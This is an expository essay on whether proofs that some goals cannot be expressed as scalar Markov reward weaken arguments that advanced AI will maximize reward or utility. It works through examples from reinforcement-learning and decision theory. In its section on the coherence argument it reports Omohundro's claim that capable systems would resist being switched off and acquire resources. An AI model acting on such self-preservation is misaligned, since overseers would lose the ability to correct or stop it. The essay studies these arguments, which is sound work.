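# Do the Limits of Scalar Reward Weaken the Case That Advanced AI Will Maximize a Utility?

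## Reward, utility and three arguments that advanced AI will maximize them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total reward. The designer chooses the rewards. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, while a robot learning to get out of a maze might receive −1 for every step it spends inside.

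Many researchers believe that any goal can be stated as maximizing a scalar reward. Some well-known arguments about the future of AI rest on that belief, or on an older one from economics, that a rational agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function. Since 2021, several groups have proved that no reward function of the usual kind captures certain goals. Whether these proofs weaken the arguments depends on what reward and utility are, and which of the two each argument relies on.

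### States, rewards and returns

In the standard model, the learner, or agent, is in some state at each step and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest observation and action if the agent cannot see the whole state.

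Take a cleaning robot with two states and two actions in each.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock | 0 |
| Dock | Leave | Floor | −1 |
| Floor | Clean | Floor | 2 |
| Floor | Return | Dock | 0 |

The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed fraction, called the discount. With a discount of 0.9, a three-step run in which the robot leaves, cleans and cleans again has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.42. Waiting at the dock for three steps returns 0, so cleaning is better. With a discount of 0.3, the cleaning run returns −1 + 0.6 + 0.18 = −0.22 and waiting is better, so the discount is part of the goal. If chance plays a role (the door sometimes jams, say), the goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over possible runs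 weighted by their probabilities.

A reward function gives a policy ordering, which ranks all the ways of behaving in the environment. Over three steps with a discount of 0.9, cleaning returns 2.42, waiting returns 0, and shuttling back and forth between dock and floor returns −1.81. If the reward for leaving rises from −1 to +0.5, cleaning is still best, at 3.92, but shuttling now returns about 0.9 and ranks above waiting. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policy but different policy orderings.

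A goal is "expressible" when some reward function reproduces it. This can mean that the reward makes the right policy optimal or, more demandingly, that it ranks all policies correctly. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2021) asked whether Alice, who has a task in mind, can always find a reward function that conveys it to Bob, a learning agent.

### Utilities and the four axioms

A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment, such as "dock, leave, floor, clean, floor, clean". A utility over histories gives each whole history one number, and the expected value of that number ranks uncertain prospects. Suppose the robot's owner has an old carpet that needs one cleaning but would be ruined by a second. Her utility might be 1 for every history with exactly one cleaning and 0 for all others. To maximize this utility, a robot on the floor must clean only if it has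 not cleaned already, but its current state does not include that information.

The usual argument that anyone's preferences should take the form of an expected utility rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem assumes that preferences over prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, meet four conditions called the expected-utility axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

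- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. A person who would as happily take the apple as the banana satisfies this axiom. A person who has no view at all on how justice ranks against mercy does not.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers the apple to the banana, and the banana to the chocolate, prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers the apple to the banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
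- Continuity: if the apple is best, the chocolate worst and the banana in between, then for some weighting of the coin the person is indifferent between the banana and a toss for apple or chocolate.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every prospect as the agent does. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build the function. The best outcome, the apple, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, the chocolate, gets 0. Continuity guarantees that some weighted coin toss between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to the person as the banana. If that coin lands on the apple 70% of the time, the banana's utility is 0.7. An even toss between apple and chocolate is then worth 0.5, so the person should turn it down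 for a banana. The scale and starting point are arbitrary, so utilities of 10, 7 and 0 would work just as well.

The theorem is only an equivalence. It does not establish that any person or machine has preferences of this kind, specify what to prefer, or restrict what counts as an outcome. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that if whole histories are taken as the outcomes, the four axioms give each history a utility without any further assumption. However, each history is then a separate item, and its value need not depend on the value of its parts.

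### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expressed the field's working belief as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." of the expected cumulative sum of "a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number. Bowling and colleagues state the hypothesis precisely as the claim that, for any preferences over prospects of histories, some reward function and discount rank all policies in the same order as those preferences do. They let the discount vary with the latest observation and action so that their version covers fixed discounts, plain sums and tasks that end and restart.

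Reward and utility are easy to confuse, since both are numbers that an agent is supposed to maximize. An agent receives reward at each step, while utility ranks whole outcomes. The cleaning robot, starting from its dock, has 1,024 possible ten-step histories, and a utility over histories can rank them in any way. A Markov reward for the same robot consists of the four numbers in the table and a discount.

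There is a simple way to turn any utility into a reward of sorts. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far:

r(step; history) = u(history followed by step) − u(history)

For the owner of the old carpet, the first cleaning then earns +1, the second −1 and every later one 0. These rewards add up to the correct totals, 1 for one cleaning and 0 for more. But the same action in the same state earns three different rewards, so the reward is not Markov, and computing it in general requires a complete memory of the past. If such rewards are allowed, the four axioms alone make the reward hypothesis true. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal indifference.

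Whether a Markov reward can express a goal also depends a good deal on what the designer includes in the state. If the state has a counter that distinguishes no cleanings, one cleaning and several, a Markov reward can then express the carpet owner's goal.

### The coherence argument

The oldest of the three arguments comes from economics. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, whatever its design, will converge on the architecture of a rational economic agent, one that maximizes expected utility. He inferred that such systems would behave in unwelcome ways. Even a chess robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would try to acquire resources, because they are useful for almost any goal.

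Omohundro expected convergence because an agent without such a utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel. In markets and natural selection, such weaknesses put an agent at a disadvantage, but only if a competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would go further, looking for every possible vulnerability and removing it as long as the repairs did not use too many resources.

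Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, works through the losses in more detail in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A person with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. He ends up with his original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy, keeping the original slice, does strictly better.

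Violations of independence are harder to punish. His example adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choice under risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

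To show how someone with these preferences can lose money, Yudkowsky notes that the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, which leaves the player with nothing half the time and otherwise lets him go on to the first pair. A switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, determines which gamble he will face if he goes on. Before the toss, he pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If he wins the toss, he faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so he pays another penny to move the switch back and has spent two cents to return it to where it started.

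Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs, and refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the formal result. He also makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as his budget allows will behave as if he had put a consistent price on a life, whether or not he has ever thought of one. Yudkowsky concludes that if people cannot see a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence running around in circles, it will look to them at least approximately like a maximizer of expected utility.

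Laid out in steps, the coherence argument runs:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the expected-utility axioms will, in some situations, give up things it values for nothing.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not go on doing that. It will correct itself, or competitors and developers will weed out the systems that fail to.
3. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
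4. So a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

A limit on what reward can express could affect the premise about losses. If a goal cannot be expressed as reward because it breaks one of the four axioms, but the goal still seems sensible, then it is less obvious that breaking the axiom is a defect that a capable agent would repair. The conclusion is about utility, however, and connecting it to reward takes a further step.

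### The specification argument

A shorter route goes through the reward hypothesis itself. Bowling and colleagues sketch it in a footnote. They pair Sutton's hypothesis with a definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together the two claims suggest that anyone who solves reinforcement learning has solved AI. The footnote raises the possibility that the implication also runs the other way: a system able to achieve everything that people mean by goals would have to maximize expected cumulative reward, "at least implicitly". They put this forward as a possibility and do not argue for it at length. In steps:

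1. For every goal there is a reward function such that serving the goal better means getting a higher expected return.
2. An advanced AI will be able to achieve whatever goals people set it.
3. To achieve a goal as well as possible is therefore to maximize the expected return of the matching reward function, even if no such function appears anywhere in the system.
4. So an advanced AI will be, at least implicitly, a maximizer of reward.

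The vulnerable premise in this argument is that every goal has a matching reward function. This is the reward hypothesis, and the impossibility theorems address only this claim.

### The training argument

The remaining argument concerns how developers train these systems. A simple reinforcement learning algorithm compares each reward with a running average of past rewards. It makes the preceding action more probable if the reward is above average and less probable if it is below. Over a long training run, behavior that earns reward replaces behavior that does not.

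Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, a paper of which Sutton is also an author, have high hopes for this process. They propose that the generic objective of maximizing reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, among them perception, language and social intelligence. It would follow that powerful reinforcement learning agents could amount to artificial general intelligence. Theirs is a thesis about where abilities come from. The training argument adds a claim about what the resulting system is after:

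1. A single reward signal can state what developers want well enough that they will train advanced systems on one.
2. Such training favors whatever behavior earns more reward, so the systems that emerge from it will earn a lot of reward in a wide range of situations.
3. A system that does this has come to have reward, or something closely tied to it, as its aim.
4. So advanced AI will pursue reward, and will go on doing so after training ends.

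The expressivity of reward functions bears on the premise that a single reward signal is enough. If no reward function captures a developer's goal, the developer has a reason to train on several signals or to add constraints besides the reward. The inference that a system trained to earn reward will aim at reward is just as contestable, but theorems about which goals a reward function can express do not settle it, because it is a claim about what training produces.

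### Three views of the limits

On one view, the limits weaken the case for expecting maximizers, because a capable agent may have a goal that no reward expresses. This view draws on work such as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which counts the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas and treats reward maximization as a special case of what agents do. Another view is that the limits apply only to Markov reward and do not affect the coherence argument, since an agent that satisfies the four axioms still has a utility over histories. Others reply that knowing an AI maximizes such a utility tells us very little about how it will behave. Their reason, given by Katja Grace in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), is that whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that history above all others.

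## The case that the limits of reward weaken these arguments

People who think that the limits of reward weaken the case for expecting maximizers start from the fact that a machine competently pursuing a goal that no reward function expresses is not maximizing a reward when it does so. They need to prove that such goals exist and that somebody might want a machine to have them, since an exotic counterexample would change little.

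### Two rooms and two jobs

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Alice cannot always convey her task to Bob through a reward function.

Alice can set Bob a task by sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, by ranking policies, or by ranking runs of a fixed length. Ranking runs lets her ask Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty. For each kind, there is at least one environment and one task that no Markov reward captures. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies only if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

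Their counterexample has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot alternates forever between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen, and on each visit either vacuums (action 1) or mops (action 2). Its owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, but doesn't care which. Let V12 be the return of the policy that vacuums the kitchen and mops the hall, and likewise for the other three policies. The owner wants V12 and V21 to be equal and to exceed both V11 and V22.

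Let k1 and k2 be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen, and h1 and h2 the rewards for the same jobs in the hall. With a discount of 0.9, all the kitchen visits together have a weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is about 5.26, and all the hall visits have a weight of about 4.74. So:

- V11 = 5.26 × k1 + 4.74 × h1
- V12 = 5.26 × k1 + 4.74 × h2
- V21 = 5.26 × k2 + 4.74 × h1
- V22 = 5.26 × k2 + 4.74 × h2

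Adding the two middle lines gives 5.26 × (k1 + k2) + 4.74 × (h1 + h2), and adding the outer two gives the same thing. Whatever the rewards are,

V12 + V21 = V11 + V22.

If V12 and V21 were both larger than V11 and V22, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward function can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, even if the owner no longer requires the acceptable ones to tie. Suppose she gives a reward of 1 for vacuuming the kitchen, 1 for mopping the hall and 0 for anything else. Then V12 is 10 and V21 is 0, although she likes those two policies equally, and the two policies she dislikes have values in between, 5.26 and 4.74.

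The addition works because the robot changes rooms whatever it does. Abel and colleagues show that no reward function can express the goal, whatever the discount and however the actions move the agent. A standard theorem guarantees that for any suboptimal policy, there is some state where changing the action does not make the policy worse. The owner's two acceptable policies differ in both rooms, so changing the action in one room makes either policy unacceptable. If one acceptable policy is suboptimal, some unacceptable policy therefore does at least as well. If both are optimal, the two jobs are equally good in every room that matters, and at least one unacceptable policy ties with them.

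Larger versions are easy to find. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward can express the goal "always move in the same direction" if all four directions are equally acceptable. The reward would have to make going up for a while and then left worse than going only up or only left, but it depends on the agent's position and not on which way the agent has been going.

The theorem guarantees only that some environments contain tasks that no reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong if read literally. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies. Some of the failures are also harmless. No reward ranks one policy above another if they differ only in a state that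 the agent never reaches, but nobody needs such a ranking.

### How common such goals are

Abel and colleagues also give a method for deciding whether a task is expressible. In a given environment, each policy has an expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The counts do not depend on the rewards, so "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, which is a routine calculation even for large problems, then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

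They used this method to estimate how often random tasks are expressible. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many some reward function could capture. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and random transitions, and each set contained two policies. They varied one feature at a time, such as the number of states, the discount, the size of the sets or how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

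In nearly all cases, reward could not express some of the sets of acceptable policies. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more, as the two-room example would suggest. Reward could express more sets when the acceptable policies only had to earn more than the others and did not have to earn the same amount. For example, an owner who objects only to mopping both rooms can make that policy earn the least by rewarding vacuuming, though her three acceptable policies then earn different amounts. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they used.

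They take the result as evidence that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. That seems right, but drawing the policies at random makes an inexpressible task likely. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, which form 3,240 pairs. Only 324 of those pairs differ in a single state, and by the argument about single changes, no other pair is expressible. People do not draw their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't show how many of their actual goals are inexpressible.

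### The best policy or the whole ordering

The owner of the two rooms can reward the robot for vacuuming the kitchen and mopping the hall, and it will do one of the two things she wanted. The same approach works quite generally. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is optimal under some reward. The designer gives 0 for the assigned action and −1 for any other. They concede that if expressing a goal only meant making one such policy optimal, the question would be "rather trivial".

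They also show that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set if and only if it contains all the policies, and only those, that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. The two-room example fails this test because permitting both jobs in both rooms allows all four policies. Rock-paper-scissors fails too. No Markov reward makes playing each move a third of the time the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

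For their main results, however, Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the whole policy ordering, because training in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, almost never finds the best policy. A reward that identifies the best policy but ranks the others incorrectly can favor the worse of two policies that training might produce.

Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid world from a well-known AI textbook, in which an agent must reach a goal square and avoid a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behavior, but it does not distinguish an agent that stands still forever from one that walks into the fire. They also found that the usual reward in this world, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, can fail to capture what a designer wants even when another reward would. The agent's moves sometimes slip sideways, and the two policies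 they marked as acceptable were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, an agent following either policy moves at right angles to it and relies on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with a reward computed for the purpose, but settled on slightly different behavior with the usual reward.

An opponent could answer that the arguments about advanced AI concern very capable systems, which will come close to the best policy, so the rest of the ordering hardly matters. This objection has some force, but the reward that makes a single chosen policy optimal is just a list of the right action in every state. To write it, the designer must already know how to do the task, and reinforcement learning is useful mainly when she does not. The specification argument also depends on the premise that serving a goal better means getting a higher expected return,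 which is a claim about an ordering of policies.

Some goals fail even the weaker test. One example is the carpet owner's goal of exactly one cleaning, if the state doesn't record past cleanings. Bowling and colleagues observe that a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past, so no Markov reward has the same optimal policies as a goal whose optimal policies all depend on the past.

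### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate's results concern three kinds of goal that people do have: balancing several objectives, being cautious about risk, and keeping options open.

Suppose a designer has several reward functions, one for each thing she cares about, and a rule for ranking policies by their returns on all of them. Scalarizing the problem means replacing these functions with a single reward function that ranks policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that if this is possible, a weighted sum of the original rewards, with fixed weights, gives the same ranking. Scalar Markov reward cannot express any other rule for combining the objectives.

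The proof again uses the expected counts of states and actions. If a rule depends only on the separate returns, it ranks two policies equally when they earn the same return on every objective, so the combined reward must give those policies equal returns too. Each return is a linear function of the counts, and a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them. The combined return is therefore a weighted sum of the separate returns. Most of the proof shows that the policies available in an environment vary in enough directions for this reasoning to apply.

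A heating controller that serves two flats shows how a sensible rule fails. Its owner judges each policy by how well the worse-off flat does under it.

| Policy | Upstairs return | Downstairs return | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Her ranking puts D first, then C, with A and B tied at the bottom. Suppose that weights u for upstairs and d for downstairs reproduced it. For C to beat both A and B, 0.4u + 0.4d must be greater than u and greater than d. Adding these two conditions gives 0.8(u + d) > u + d, which is possible only if u + d is negative. But for D to beat C, 0.5(u + d) must be greater than 0.4(u + d), so u + d must be positive. No weights can therefore reproduce her ranking, and by the theorem no other scalar Markov reward can either. Equal weights come closest to her intent, but they rank A, which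 leaves downstairs cold, level with D and above C.

Skalse and Abate derive the same result for other familiar rules. One ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. Another counts how many objectives reach a set threshold. A third maximizes one objective as long as another stays above a floor. The result has exceptions for each rule, but only where the rule doesn't have to balance objectives. For instance, a reward can express judging by the worst score if the same flat always scores lower, because the owner can then reward comfort in that flat alone.

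In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use the limits of weighted sums against Silver and colleagues' *Reward is enough*, which relies on the assumption that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They accept that it can, but object that some good compromises are not the best choice under any weighting. If the heating controller could choose only among A, B and C, an owner might well want C. But with any positive weights, C scores 40% of their sum, while at least one of A and B scores half or more. Silver and colleagues had described methods for several objectives as special cases, and expected a solution to the general problem of scalar reward to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

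Strict priority matters most for safety. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. A large penalty does not reproduce this preference. If the catastrophe carries a penalty of 1,000,000 and a finished errand earns 1, a reward maximizer will accept any added risk below one in a million to finish another errand, and a bigger penalty only lowers that threshold. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the preference needs a reward with two parts, compared in order. In their illustration, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a small map because the way there is riskier. When it starts from a square where both directions are equally safe, it goes for the reward. It must track its probability of staying safe and its expected reward separately.

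The impossibility result depends on risks that can be arbitrarily small. If an environment has finitely many states and the agent can't randomize, it has only finitely many policies. There is then a smallest nonzero difference in risk between policies, so some penalty is large enough to make the agent always put safety first. A designer who fully understood the environment could calculate that penalty. Without that knowledge she would have to guess, and if she guessed too low, the agent would give up some safety to complete more errands.

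### Caution about risk

Most people would take a sure $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists model this by giving each extra dollar less utility than the one before. A designer might hope to make a reinforcement learning agent similarly cautious by finding a second reward function whose return is, say, the square root of the original return.

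Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount is at least 0.5, none of the standard economic formulas for risk aversion, applied to the return from an existing reward, can be expressed as a Markov reward. Under that condition, if two reward functions rank all conceivable infinite runs in the same order, the return under one must be a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. Such a change leaves every choice between gambles the same, so it cannot introduce risk aversion.

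For example, suppose the discount is 0.5 and three kinds of step earn 0, 0.5 and 1. A run that earns 0.5 at every step has a return of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. A run that earns 1 once and 0 forever after also returns 1, so the two tie. Suppose new rewards x, y and z replace these three without changing how any runs rank. The constant run now returns 2y and the other returns z + x. These must still tie, so y is exactly halfway between x and z. A cautious agent would need y to be more than halfway from x to z. For any discount of 0.5 or more, ties like this one exist between mixtures of any two kinds of step, and together they determine all the new rewards up to scale and starting point.

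The proof does not cover discount factors below 0.5, but this hardly matters in practice, where 0.9 or more is typical. A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns every conceivable run, including those that a particular environment rules out. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to a state before the end, the last state identifies the whole run, so a designer can give each run any value she likes by rewarding its last state. Skalse and Abate accept this exception but think it has little use, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and her reward would not produce the same behavior in other environments.

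Vamplew and colleagues quote a passage in which Silver and colleagues also claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. The theorem contradicts this claim for Markov rewards outside such special environments. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward can't depend on that amount unless the state includes it.

### Keeping a way back

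The remaining kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

Formally, a modal reward depends on the current state, the action, and the transition function (the rule that gives the probability of each next state). Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the same policy ordering as the modal reward. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that one ordinary reward could replace it everywhere.

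Both halves of the result follow almost directly from the definitions, but the result still has substance, as an example shows. Imagine two buildings, each with a hall and a storeroom. In one, the storeroom door opens from both sides, while in the other it locks behind anyone who enters. A robot has orders never to be anywhere it cannot get back from. One policy is to wait in the hall, and another is to walk into the storeroom and stay there. Each policy produces the same sequence of states and actions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward gives it the same return in both. But walking into the storeroom breaks the order only in the building where the door locks, and waiting in the hall breaks it in neither. No single reward can rank the two policies as equal in one building and unequal in the other. Letting the reward depend on the past would not help, because the histories are also the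 same.

An opponent can fairly reply that the designer should write a different reward for each building. Skalse and Abate answer that she would then have to work out, state by state, whether the robot could return, whereas reinforcement learning is attractive because it works in environments nobody has mapped. Their objection concerns labor and knowledge, and it would be weaker for a machine that could map its surroundings itself.

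These goals have practical uses. A simulation may understate real-world risks, so an agent trained in one may be safer in the real world if it avoids both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly reach them. Research on preventing unwanted side effects of AI systems often relies on the same idea.

Abel and colleagues prove a related theorem, that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward captures it in both. Their example is more fragile because it works only for rewards that depend on the state alone. The task requires one action in one state and the other action in another, and the two actions' effects are swapped between the environments. A reward that also depends on the action can capture the task in both environments by giving 1 for the required action in each state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for such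 rewards too, and the example of the two buildings is one.

### From the reward hypothesis to the specification argument

Skalse and Abate drew the boldest conclusion from these theorems in their 2022 workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They argue that the hypothesis is about all goals, and that they have disproved it by finding many natural, easily described goals that no scalar Markov reward can express. In a later version of the paper, with a milder title, they conclude that standard reward functions are limited in important ways.

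*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, whose authors include Abel and Ho, makes the broader criticism that writing down a Markov reward forces a goal to obey five conditions, the four expected-utility axioms and temporal indifference. Designers should therefore ask whether that is always appropriate. The paper's main example comes from ethics, where some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on the subject, points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward function scores everything on one scale, so it cannot represent a goal that treats two things as incomparable.

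Despite its title, the paper grants that the reward hypothesis does not really deserve to be called a dogma, and it does not ask researchers to abandon it. It recommends that they understand what they give up when they write down a reward, and that they be open to other ways of describing goals, such as logical formulas or constraints. Abel and Ho's later paper develops this by comparing reward to a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over policies that the whole reward function expresses, and two functions that express the same preferences mean the same thing. On this account a reward function is a notation for a goal, so we can ask which goals it leaves out, as we can of any notation.

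Agents may still be able to learn the goals that a scalar reward cannot express. Skalse and Abate list existing learning algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and risk aversion. They suggest that if a rule for combining several returns is smooth enough, a program can adjust its policy directly in the direction that improves the combined score. They also sketch, but have not built or tested, a method for modal tasks. The agent would keep a separate running estimate of, for example, how easily it could get back to the start, and its main reward would depend on that estimate.

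Vamplew and colleagues add that intelligent animals already have several objectives. Evolution may select only for reproductive success, but animals pursue food, water, company and sex, often without representing reproduction as a goal. They argue that no single signal could combine these drives, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is weak, because a single reward function can easily make pain more urgent if the state records how hungry and how badly hurt the animal is. The comparison with animals is better evidence that intelligence can develop with several objectives than that a single reward could never describe the result.

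The view most clearly weakens the specification argument, whose first premise is that every goal has a matching reward function. If that function must be Markov and must reproduce the whole policy ordering, the two rooms are a counterexample to the premise. A defender could restrict the premise to goals worth giving to an advanced AI, but Skalse and Abate, and Shakerinava and colleagues, found no general scalar reward for several of the goals people are most likely to give a powerful machine: looking after the worse-off party, putting safety strictly first, being cautious with large stakes, and preserving the ability to go back.

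Without that premise, the rest of the argument fails, because achieving a goal as well as possible is then not always the same as maximizing the expected return of some reward function. A system that could achieve everything people mean by goals would sometimes have to do something other than maximize reward, contrary to the possibility that Bowling and colleagues raised in their footnote.

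## The case that the limits apply to reward and not to utility

One can accept that no Markov reward expresses the two-room goal and still expect advanced AI to maximize a utility. A Markov reward cannot express that goal because it does not depend on what the robot did on its last visit. The coherence argument's conclusion is only that a capable agent acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, and that function can rate whole histories, including what happened on earlier visits.

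The owner of the kitchen and the hall could have such a utility. Suppose a history earns one point for each job that differs from the one before it, with later points discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. A robot that vacuums the kitchen and mops the hall then earns a point at every step after the first, for a total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A robot that does the reverse also earns 9, and a robot that does the same job in both rooms earns 0, which matches the owner's ranking of the four policies.

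### Paying out a utility step by step

A reward can reproduce any such utility if it may depend on the past. In the history-based reward that Bowling and colleagues define, each step earns the change it makes to the utility u of the history so far. They call such a step, one observation together with the action that follows it, a transition. Over a run of three transitions t₁, t₂ and t₃, the rewards add up to

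[u(t₁) − u(empty)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)].

The middle terms cancel, which leaves u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(empty). The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so u(empty) can be 0, and the rewards then sum to the utility of the run. Since this holds for every run, the expected sum of rewards equals the expected utility, and both rank policies the same way. The derivation assumes only that u exists, which the four expected-utility axioms guarantee.

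Computing this reward can require a complete memory of the past, so Bowling and colleagues object that a bounded agent, or a bounded observer watching the agent, might not be able to do it. The cleaning robot has more than 10³⁰ possible hundred-step histories, and an arbitrary utility could give each one an unrelated value.

The objection that the reward is too hard to compute applies equally to the utility. Anyone who can compute u before and after a step can subtract to get the reward, so the reward is hardly harder to compute than the utility. A machine that actually calculates a utility over histories must use one that depends on a manageable summary of the past. The coherence argument does not require this calculation, since an agent can act as if it maximized a utility that nobody computes. The objection matters more to the specification and training arguments if they require someone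 to produce the reward.

### When a reward can ignore the past

To find out which preferences a Markov reward can express, Bowling and colleagues add the temporal indifference axiom to the usual four. The axiom is easiest to understand without discounting. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent gets a very good history or a dull one, and one of the two must begin with an extra transition, such as a minute's wait. The axiom says that the agent doesn't care which history starts with the wait, because the chance of waiting is the same either way and the wait is equally bad before either history.

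In general, each transition t has its own discount γ(t), between 0 and 1. The axiom requires that putting t in front of two prospects A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). Since the axiom is about preferences and not numbers, Bowling and colleagues state it as indifference between two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

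Their Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some utility represents them that has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. Here t is the first transition and h is everything after it. For the cleaning robot with a discount of 0.9, a single cleaning is worth 2 and two cleanings are worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. If the robot first has to leave the dock, which costs 1, the two cleanings are worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 2.42 and the single cleaning is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The difference between them was 1.8 before the extra step and is 1.62 after it, which is 0.9 times as much.

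A short proof shows that the axiom lets utility be written in terms of reward. Let A be a history h and B the empty history. The first gamble then gives t·h or the empty history, and the second gives t alone or h. By the axiom, the agent is indifferent between them, so their expected utilities are equal. Multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), where u(t) is the reward. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom, as the cleaning example illustrates.

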